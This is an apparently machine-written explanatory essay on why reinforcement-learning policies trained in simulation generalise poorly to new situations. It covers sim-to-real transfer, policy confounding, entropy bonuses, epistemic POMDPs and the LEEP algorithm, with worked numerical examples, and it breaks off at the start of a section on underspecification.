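# Why AI policies trained in simulation fail in situations absent from training, and whether they can relearn in time

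## Policies, simulators and situations absent from training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a numerical score, called a reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and language models. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that determines what a system does next based on what it observes. Engineers mostly train robot policies in a simulated environment, a program that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, before using them on the real task.

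A policy can practise one family of situations millions of times in simulation and become fast and reliable at it, yet fail in a situation that looks almost the same to a person. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies that do badly on slightly adjusted versions of their training environment, and that often fail when the only change is the random number used to generate the starting set-up. This raises the questions of how repeated practice narrows a policy, why the narrowed policy fails in unfamiliar situations (including some that are easier than the ones it mastered), and whether it can change its behaviour, or someone can retrain it, in time to act.

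### The loop, with a walking robot

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and rubble. The state is the full condition of the robot and the ground under it. The policy, a neural network, receives only part of the state, called the observation: the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the policy's own previous actions, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding terrain. Fifty times a second, the policy outputs an action, here a target position for every joint. The simulator computes the physics and returns the next observation and a reward.

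The reward in this case is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones pay the robot for matching a commanded speed and direction. Others penalise collisions, high joint torques and jerky movement, and one pays for longer steps. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the body hits the ground or after 20 seconds. The return adds up the rewards of the episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

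Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the average return over simulated episodes.

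Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics card. Each robot took 24 steps between weight updates, and training ran for 1,500 updates. The total of about 147 million steps took under 20 minutes. A single physical robot would have needed 34 days of continuous walking to take as many steps, and it would have fallen often in the early days.

Safety is the other reason to simulate. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, wants its agents to learn about common dangers in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, and to apply what they learn in places they have never been. Kirk and colleagues also judge that the algorithms need too much practice, and are too unsafe while practising, to learn from scratch in the real world.

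Work since 2021 has used the same approach. *Multi-Gait Learning* also used 4,096 parallel copies and then put the policy on a physical humanoid with no further training. Training has become faster, though. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a full-body walking policy in that time on one graphics card, with thousands of parallel environments. They care about speed because nobody gets the simulator right the first time. Engineers train a policy, put it on the robot, discover something the simulator left out, correct the simulator, and train again.

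ANYmal showed a small mismatch of this kind. The physical robot took terrain heights from a map it built with a laser scanner, and the map was poor. The robot was less robust than its simulated copies, mostly at high speed, so Rudin and colleagues capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. Roboticists call such a loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

### Contexts

A precise definition of "absent from training" requires a description of what training contained. The usual description is a *contextual Markov decision process*. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) specifies that the context then stays constant until the episode ends. The context can affect where the episode starts, what the policy observes, how the world responds to an action, and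 what earns reward, but not which actions are available.

For ANYmal, the context includes the type of terrain, its difficulty, the commanded velocity, and a friction coefficient drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.25. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, the context is the seed number the program uses to build a level. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine the context could be the patient. An opponent in a game can also be part of the context if we treat the opponent's strategy as part of how the world responds, though their survey does not cover multiplayer games.

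The policy may or may not receive the context as an input. ANYmal's policy receives terrain heights but no friction reading, so it can detect slippery ground only from the motion of its own body.

Training covers a subset of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and testing uses another set, $C_{\text{test}}$. The standard Procgen protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range of levels the program can build. $R(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over contexts drawn from a set $C$. Training raises $R(\pi, C_{\text{train}})$, but the person deploying the policy wants a high $R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$.

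The definition does not require the training contexts to be related to the new ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a process in which practice in some contexts is useless in the others, so any expectation that a policy will generalise depends on a further assumption about how the contexts resemble one another. People who disagree about whether a policy "should have" coped with a new situation are often disagreeing about that assumption.

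### Three ways to be new

**New contexts from the same distribution.** The simulator generates more contexts from the training distribution, and the policy faces them zero-shot, meaning without practising in them first. Examples are a new Procgen level or, for ANYmal, a friction value of 0.83 if that exact value never came up in training. This test detects memorisation, but the new contexts are not out-of-distribution, a term best kept for situations that were impossible or extremely rare under the training distribution.

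Extrapolation tests a policy on **values beyond the trained range**. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built this test for six simulated control tasks. In one task, a two-legged runner trains with joint friction between 0.5 and 1.1. It is then tested with friction from 0.2 to 0.5 or from 1.1 to 1.4, and with motor power and body density also outside their trained ranges.

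**Changes of a kind that training never varied.** Here the policy has had no occasion to learn that the quantity can change at all. Rudin and colleagues varied friction and terrain but trained each policy on one robot body. When they wanted ANYmal to carry a fixed arm, which added about 20 per cent to its weight, they trained a new policy for it. (They do not report how the old one would have done.)

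Published results don't always separate these cases. Packer and colleagues report an "extrapolation" score that combines three pairings of training and test conditions. In two of the three, the policy trained with every parameter fixed, so by the division above those two test unvaried change. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes when it trained and tested at fixed default values. It succeeded in 71 per cent when it trained and tested over the same range of values, and its extrapolation score was 48. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the three numbers were 86, 40 and 10. Because Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained at fixed values would struggle in the middle range and fail in the extreme one, the size of the drops is less informative than the fact that they occur and their order.

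Situations described as "unseen" can also be close to those in training. In a common test, an agent must find a goal in a dark room, with test goals in places where no training goal stood. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that if training goals were scattered all over the room, the agent can reach a new one by blending routes it already knows. In that paper's own test, goals and obstacles are near the centre during training and at the edge during testing. Kirk and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the agent has met each condition in training but not the combination. For example, slippery stairs are a new combination for a robot that has practised on stairs only with good grip and on slippery ground only where it was flat.

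It also matters which part of the process changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the label "out-of-distribution" does not specify this. For a walking robot, the label could mean starting on its back (a new initial state), a fogged scanner (observation), ice (dynamics) or an order to crouch (reward). Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods for improving generalisation along similar lines. Researchers have not studied the four equally. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. New layouts and appearances are easier to program than new physics, so researchers know more about them.

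A situation absent from training is not necessarily harder than those the policy trained on. In Packer and colleagues' pole-balancing task, a long, light pole is difficult to keep upright. A pole heavier than any in training might be easier to keep upright, but it would still be outside the trained range.

### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of lost performance is the difference between a policy's score in its training contexts and its score in contexts held back for testing:

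$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose a robot earns a return of 1 for crossing a piece of terrain and 0 for failing. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Training terrains | Held-back terrains | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Random actions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The random policy has the smallest gap but is useless. The choice between A and B is less obvious. A crosses more of the unfamiliar terrain, but B will perform in deployment much as it did in training, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge can be useful. They recommend reporting the test score first, with the gap alongside it.

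The gap can also hide a failure to generalise when the test is easier than training. If the held-back terrains are easier than the training ones, policy A might score 0.95 on both and show no gap, even though a policy that had learned to walk in general would have scored 1.00. A small gap on an easier test is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, while a large gap is striking because the difficulty of the task can't explain it. A policy also has a separate gap for each test set, and each gap is hard to interpret without knowing in what way the test situations were new.

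### Adaptation and relearning

A policy can respond to a new situation in two ways, by adaptation or by relearning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) distinguishes them by writing the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_t$ is a record of what has happened so far. (The paper calls this record the "context", a different meaning from the one used above.) Adaptation adds to the record but leaves the weights unchanged, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$, while relearning changes the weights, $\theta_{t+1} \neq \theta_t$.

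When a robot trained in a simulator without ice has to walk on ice, a policy with no memory gives the same response whenever it gets the same observation, so it responds to the tenth slip as it did to the first. A policy with memory can infer from the first few slips that the ground is slippery and shorten its steps. This is adaptation, and it requires no new training run. Kirk and colleagues consider it compatible with a zero-shot test if it happens within the episode. Relearning means that engineers add ice to the simulator and train the policy again, or that the robot updates its own weights from its falls.

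Explanations of how a network with fixed weights adapts are partly conjecture. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relays the hypothesis that such a network has learned to run its own learning algorithm each time it processes its record. Whatever the mechanism, the ability comes from training. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a robot's use of new evidence depends on the relationships it learned between earlier evidence and later action. A policy can therefore lack the right adaptation, just as it can lack the right action, because nothing in training required it.

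Adapting from a record and changing the weights also differ in how long their effects last. Huang and colleagues observe that where a system stores new information determines how much effort it takes to acquire, how long it persists and how it can be reset. An adapted robot returns to its old behaviour when its record is cleared, whereas new weights persist until somebody restores the old ones. Kirk and colleagues add that in high-stakes uses, engineers would probably have to repeat their safety checks after every change of weights, which would make relearning slower than the training time alone suggests. A system can use both methods, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) argues for studying them together in language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step.

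### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that a failure follows from stated assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard methods can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy in new contexts, even when those contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts. Their proof does not establish how often this happens in real systems.

**Controlled tests** let an experimenter change only friction, for example, and attribute the drop in score to that change. They are the best evidence about causes. However, the experimenter chooses which changes to test, and the policy is usually trained and tested in the same simulator, so the tests don't reveal errors in the simulator's physics.

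**Hardware trials** catch that error. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), a policy trained in 128 varied copies of the simulator looked good in simulation, but on the physical robot it was less stable and earned much lower rewards than one trained in 8,192. Hardware trials also test more realistically whether a policy can relearn in time, because a falling robot can't be paused the way a simulator can. But they tend to be small, and many things change at once in the physical world, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

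Case reports describe a deployed system that failed in use. One good report is enough to show that a failure happens outside the laboratory. It can't show how often the failure happens, because people don't write up uneventful runs, and the cause it gives is usually reconstructed afterward.

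## Theory of how repeated training narrows a policy

A policy usually begins training by acting almost at random. By the end, it takes one action nearly every time in each situation it has practised. Most of this change is the improvement the engineers wanted, but training also removes alternatives that were nearly as good.

### Reward training concentrates probability

The effect appears even in a single choice between action A, which pays 1.0, and action B, which pays 0.9. The policy keeps a number $\theta(a)$, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

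$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(a')}}$$

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, shift the logits in the direction that raises the average reward. For a single choice, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the update as

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[r(a) - \bar r\,\big]$$

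where $\eta$ is the step size, $r(a)$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the current policy.

Any mixture of 1.0 and 0.9 averages more than 0.9, so B is below average at every update, however good it is in absolute terms. With $\eta = 1$, each update raises A's logit by $0.1\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)$ and lowers B's by the same amount, which is 0.025 at even odds. Starting from even odds, B's probability falls to 0.1 after about 66 updates, to 0.01 after 540 and to 0.001 after 5,060, by which point the average reward has risen from 0.95 to 0.9999. If B's reward were 0.99, the decline would take ten times as long, but B's probability would still head towards zero, because the size of the reward gap affects only the speed of the decline.

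If A stops earning reward when B's probability is 0.001, the policy needs 1,000 tries on average to sample B once, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't sample B in its first 1,000 tries. In a simulator with 4,096 parallel robots, about four would try B in the first round. A single physical robot making 20-second attempts would take about five and a half hours on average to try B once. That first success raises B's probability only to about 0.006 (again with $\eta = 1$), and the policy needs about 200 more tries before B is roughly as likely as A.

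Even a learner that sees both rewards every time, without having to sample B, recovers slowly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The update multiplies each action's advantage by the action's own probability, so evidence in favour of an action the policy rarely chooses has almost no effect. In the two-action example, this learner needs about 565 updates to return to even odds. Hedge, an older algorithm that adds each reward to the logit without that multiplication, needs 8 from the same starting point.

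Hennes and colleagues tested the two rules on matching pennies, where a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant.

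The comparison from equal starting points hides how far Hedge widens the gap between the two logits during original training. Over the same 5,060 updates, Hedge would have opened a gap of 506, and would then need about 560 updates to close it, almost exactly as many as the policy gradient. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar slowdown in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed every 3,000 iterations. After a change, Hedge and a closely related rule slowed down markedly, while another rule, BNN, adjusted quickly. The time needed to relearn therefore depends on the length of training before the change as well as on the learning rule.

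Hennes and colleagues' remedy, NeuRD, leaves out the multiplication by $\pi(a)$, and it adapted faster than the policy gradient in small card games. But a learner that sees only the reward of the action it sampled has to divide that reward by the action's probability, to correct for how rarely it samples some actions. In the ordinary policy gradient, the multiplication cancels this division. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the updates have higher variance without the multiplication.

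Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of update can settle permanently on the worse action. They study the natural policy gradient, which matches Hedge in the single-choice case and which they describe as the prototype for PPO. If the learner in the two-action example starts from even odds, with a step size of 1, and samples B first, B's logit rises by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and its probability rises to 0.86. After three samples of B in a row, B's probability is 98 per cent. Starting from even odds, the learner has about a 39 per cent chance of never trying A, even though A has the higher reward. Mei and colleagues also show that any algorithm in a broad class either reaches the best action with certainty but slowly, or learns faster but sometimes commits to the wrong one. They think this is why results in practice depend so much on the random seed. Their proof assumes noiseless rewards, and they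 leave open how much PPO's limits on the size of each update would change these results.

### The policy gathers its own data

In a longer task, each action also determines which situations the policy meets next, and therefore which ones it can learn about. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason why separating training and test data in the usual way works poorly in reinforcement learning. The paper divides situations into those the policy meets when it acts as it usually does, those it could reach by acting differently, and those that no behaviour could reach from the training start.

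The narrowing compounds over a sequence of choices. Suppose a policy can reach part of a simulated environment only by making three unusual choices in a row. If it makes each choice a tenth of the time, it gets there once in 1,000 episodes. Once training has cut each probability to 0.01, it gets there once in a million. Rudin and colleagues' 147-million-step run with ANYmal comes to about 147,000 full-length episodes, so over a run of that length such a policy would probably not reach that part again. Attempts also get shorter as a policy improves, which leaves less room for detours. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from about 11 turns to 4 in one language-model agent, and cites other work in which training reduced the range of a model's behaviour.

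The policy's outputs for the abandoned region keep changing. All situations share the same network weights, so every update for a common situation also shifts the outputs for rare ones, and no reward corrects the shift.

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) used a small maze to isolate this process. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, so it must remember the colour to choose the matching goal at the far end. It receives a reward of +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. Early in training the agent wanders, and its location carries little information about the signal. Later it settles on one route for green and another for purple. From then on its location alone reveals which signal it saw, so the network can stop remembering the signal without losing reward.

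Suau and colleagues make this exact. To predict rewards under any behaviour at all, a network needs two facts, the signal and the current location. To predict them under the trained policy, it needs only the location. In the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(\cdot)$ means placing the agent somewhere by force,

$$R^{\pi}(\text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\text{green goal})) = \pm 1$$

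An agent that walks to the green goal by habit must have seen the green signal, but one placed there could have seen either signal. This is called *policy confounding* because the policy's own habits create the correlation between the agent's location and the signal.

To test it, they trained agents with PPO and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slide from one route to the other. Every position an agent could reach with the ice was also reachable in the original maze. Averaged over ten runs, the score on ice at first rose along with the training score, but it fell once the agents had committed to their preferred routes, while the training score stayed high. Continuing to practice after they had mastered the task therefore made the agents worse at recovering from a slip.

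DQN, an algorithm that learns from a stored record of past experience, did well on ice when the record held 100,000 steps, because it still included earlier policies' wandering. With only the latest 10,000 steps, its score fell. Making DQN act at random a tenth of the time restored its score even with the smaller record. For PPO, replacing 20 per cent of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze, but random actions were not enough in a second task, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

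These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. But they cite earlier studies in which agents used a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far they had got. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), lists five studies that report evidence of policy confounding.

Witty and colleagues found a more striking case in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid. They started a trained DQN agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in. The agent had slightly less left to do, yet it scored about a tenth of what it usually did. Training always began from an empty grid, so even a larger record of experience would not have contained this exact position. Korkmaz treats incomplete exploration as one of the root causes of poor generalisation,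 but no amount of exploration could have reached this position.

### Stored answers and search

A trained network does a fixed, fairly small amount of computation for each observation. The heavy computation took place during training, and the network now produces an amortised answer, which it learned during training and can output in a single pass. The alternative is search, in which a program evaluates possible actions and their consequences each time it makes a decision.

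In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning for 15.3 billion position-move pairs. Making these estimates one after another would have taken about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. In play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

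The network solved 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training, so it cannot be a lookup table. Against human players online it reached a fast-game rating of 2895, grandmaster level. Stored answers can therefore generalise well within the range of positions that arise in ordinary games.

Search still adds a great deal to playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by self-play, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor. Each program has a policy output that proposes moves and a value output that evaluates positions. They tested each output alone and then the whole program with a search of 400 simulations per move.

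| Tournament rating | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero rated 693 Elo points higher with search than with its policy output alone, so by the standard Elo formula the version with search should take about 98 per cent of the points in a match between the two. In the same tournament, the 270-million-parameter network rated 2299, while the Stockfish setting that produced its training data rated 2711. The comparison across programs is loose because they differ in training method and in how much of the game's history they receive as input.

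The same caution applies to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play and beat an earlier champion-level version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It combined its network with search in both training and play, so the result reflects the search as well as the network's stored answers.

Stored answers have improved since AlphaZero. Leela's value output without search comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a later Leela design, beats their own networks of similar size while using less computation. But search still adds 440 points to Leela's value output, so better training has not made search redundant.

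The 270-million-parameter network's rating also fell to 2299 against other programs online. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the two groups of players are hard to compare and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They traced one weakness in detail to positions the network is winning easily. If one move leads to checkmate in three and another in five, both get the top score. Because the network doesn't remember its last move or search ahead, it may start towards one checkmate, switch to the other and let a won game end in a draw. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose between the top moves in such positions.

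Search can overrule a bad stored answer in an unfamiliar situation because it works from the situation itself. But it needs an accurate model of what each action will do. AlphaZero's search also depends on the network to suggest which moves to examine, so a move to which the network gives almost no probability may get almost no search.

### Keeping alternatives open

The usual way to slow the concentration of probability is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, is zero when the policy always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, training maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)r(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$, and the best policy is no longer the one that always picks A. It is

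$$\pi(a) \propto e^{r(a)/\alpha}$$

For the two-action example this gives:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Probability of B | Reward given up per try | Average tries before sampling B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 149 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 4 |

The entropy bonus protects an action according to how much reward it earned in training. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy would choose a third action with zero reward about once in 30,000 tries. The bonus therefore preserves good substitutes for A, but it barely protects an action that was useless in training and becomes the right one after a change.

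The main drawback of an entropy bonus is lost reward. Mei and colleagues note that when a learner can compute its updates exactly, the bonus speeds up training, but the learner then converges on the best policy for the objective that includes the bonus. Over a long task, the reward lost at each decision adds up. In some tasks, random actions also lower reward sharply. Suau and colleagues cite a textbook example in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. If the walker steps at random often enough, a longer route further from the edge becomes the best one.

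*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds the bonus at every step and counts future entropy as part of the return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

This rewards the policy both for varying its current action and for reaching situations where it will still have several good options. Suau and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine prove that such training solves some problems of robustness to altered dynamics. The guarantee covers only some kinds of change, and the policy still gets less reward when nothing changes.

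Other methods keep a repertoire of complete solutions, such as several gaits that use a robot's legs differently. If the robot is damaged, it can search the repertoire for a gait that still works. It can use its best gait until something goes wrong, so it loses no reward in the meantime. These methods require training and storing many solutions, and detecting when the current one has failed. Mei and colleagues advise running a fast algorithm several times and keeping the best result, which requires similar extra training but discards the spare solutions.

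Narrowing is appropriate when the task will stay the same and the rejected actions really are worse. Suau and colleagues point out that habits save memory, computation and data, and that exploration can be unacceptable where mistakes are dangerous. But narrowing is a weakness in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

Between these cases, the answer depends on how often the world changes. In the two-action example, a policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives up about 0.027 units of reward per try while A still gives reward. When A stops giving reward, a policy that tries B once in 1,000 tries loses about 900 units before it first samples B, while the broader policy loses about 2.5. If both switch to B as soon as they find it, the broader policy earns more overall only if A stops giving reward more often than about once in 33,000 tries. This calculation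 assumes that a failed try has no consequence beyond the lost reward. On a staircase, the first failure may be a fall that breaks the robot before either policy tries B.

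## Theory of why a narrowed policy fails in unfamiliar situations

Narrowing does little harm as long as the policy's preferred action is the right one. In an unfamiliar situation, the preferred action is sometimes wrong, and the outcome then depends on what the policy does next.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works in 95 per cent of zoos, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure unambiguously. The robot trains in a limited number of zoos, and with enough practice it reads all of their maps correctly. The map therefore has a small advantage in training, which is enough to make the robot stop peeking, as in the two-action example.

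Suppose the policy reads 80 per cent of new maps correctly. It will find the otters in 80 per cent of new zoos, whereas peeking, the method it abandoned, would have found them in 95 per cent. More practice in the training zoos can't bring peeking back, because peeking is the worse choice in all of them. The policy can fail this way even when the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos.

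### How a visible task becomes partly hidden

The map contains everything the robot needs, so nothing about the task is hidden in the usual sense. But several ways of reading maps can fit every training zoo and still give different results in a new one, and the robot cannot know which is correct.

In a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the policy can't observe something that affects the results of its actions. Ghosh and colleagues show that training on a limited set of contexts turns even a fully visible task into a POMDP at test time. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part is a gap in the learner's knowledge.

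Let $M$ be a "world", a complete specification of how the environment behaves in every context, including those left out of training. Let $D$ be all the evidence from training. Before training, each world has a prior probability $P(M)$. After training, it has a posterior probability $P(M \mid D)$, which is zero for worlds that contradict the evidence. An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one world from the posterior, and that world stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy observes the state, including the context, but not which world it is in.

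Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ in world $M$, the central proposition is

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big]$$

The left-hand side of the equation is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right-hand side is the return to expect at test time, given what training revealed. Both sides average the same returns over the same possible worlds, so the equation nearly restates the definitions. It is useful because researchers already know a lot about POMDPs. The best policy for a POMDP usually has a memory and changes its behaviour as evidence comes in, and it may take some actions only to gain information. If the policy can't have a memory, the best one may have to act partly at random.

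Ghosh and colleagues argue that standard training algorithms look for a policy that has no memory and always responds to a state in the same way, because in a fully visible task some policy of this kind is as good as any other. They also prove that the best policy for new contexts may take actions that are not optimal in any of the worlds consistent with training. Peeking is an example, since reading the map correctly would be better in each of those worlds.

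### The price of repeating a mistake

Ghosh and colleagues built a small experiment to isolate the effect. The policy receives a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess its category. Each wrong guess incurs a penalty of 1, and the policy then guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when the policy guesses correctly.

Suppose there are 10 labels, an episode lasts at most 100 guesses, each wrong guess loses 1 point, and a policy's first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture loses nothing on those pictures and 100 points on each of the others, an average of 10 points per picture. Another policy rules out each wrong label and picks at random from the rest. When its first guess is wrong, it makes four more wrong guesses on average before it finds the right label among the remaining nine. It therefore loses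 an average of 5 points on a tenth of the pictures, or 0.5 points per picture overall.

Both policies lose nothing on training pictures that they both label correctly at the first attempt, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the task allowed only one guess, they would also tie on new pictures, with a loss of 0.1 each, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the later guesses. To reduce its loss to 0.5 through accuracy alone, the repeating policy would have to label 99.5 per cent of new pictures correctly at the first attempt.

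When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on this task, it behaved like the repeating policy. They compared it with two variants that made the same first guess. After a mistake, one variant guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures. The same failure occurs in mazes, because a policy that walks into a wall sees the same view as before and walks into the wall again.

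Randomness helps a policy that has no memory, but the amount matters. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy for the guessing task picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If the favourite has a 90 per cent chance and the other nine labels share the rest equally, the policy should pick the favourite only half the time. Its average loss is then about 2.6, much better than 10 but worse than 0.5. If a picture's label were certain, picking it only half the time would lose 1 on average for no benefit.

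An entropy bonus is a flawed remedy because it takes no account of how uncertain the situation is. A maze-solver should go straight to the exit in mazes like those it practised on, and explore at random only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, though for certain goal-reaching tasks the bonus happens to solve a version of the epistemic POMDP.

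How much of this applies to real systems depends on whether they, like the guessing task, give immediate feedback and allow unlimited mistakes. A robot that falls on its first wrong step cannot use mistakes to rule out options. The zookeeper example fits that robot better, because the policy has to choose the cautious method before it makes a mistake.

The more serious assumption is that the true world is drawn from the prior. If the prior gives no probability to icy ground, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is no better prepared for ice than any other policy, and the equation no longer gives its expected return there. The theory therefore holds for new contexts from the training distribution. If a condition that never varied in training changes, the theory helps only if someone included that change in the prior.

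### LEEP: using disagreement as a warning

Nobody can compute the posterior for a task with camera images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it. Their algorithm, LEEP, uses PPO to train four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. The levels are drawn with replacement, so each policy misses more than a third of them. Where the levels don't determine the right action, the four policies may disagree.

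LEEP combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and three policies go left with probability 0.9 while the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas plain averaging would go left 70 per cent of the time. If all four go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy, so it becomes more random only where the four differ. Training penalises each policy for departing from the combined one.

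They tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large generalisation gap. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in Bigfish. It narrowed the gap in all four. The PPO baseline already had an entropy bonus, so LEEP's improvement was beyond what that bonus's randomness provided.

When PPO trained on only 50 levels of Maze, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. PPO's below-random score fits the looping explanation, because a policy that keeps walking into the same wall never reaches the exit, even by chance as a random policy sometimes does.

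Ghosh and colleagues removed parts of LEEP to see which ones improved its results. In Maze, four policies without the penalty beat PPO but fell short of LEEP, and averaging the policies' probabilities was worse than taking the highest. These results support the theory's practical advice, at least in games where the method had the most room to help. They are weaker evidence that the epistemic POMDP is the main cause of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the whole set of possible worlds, and a better approximation may be hard to scale up.

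### Policies that tie in training

LEEP depends on the fact that different policies can do equally well in training but act differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, determine which of these models it returns.

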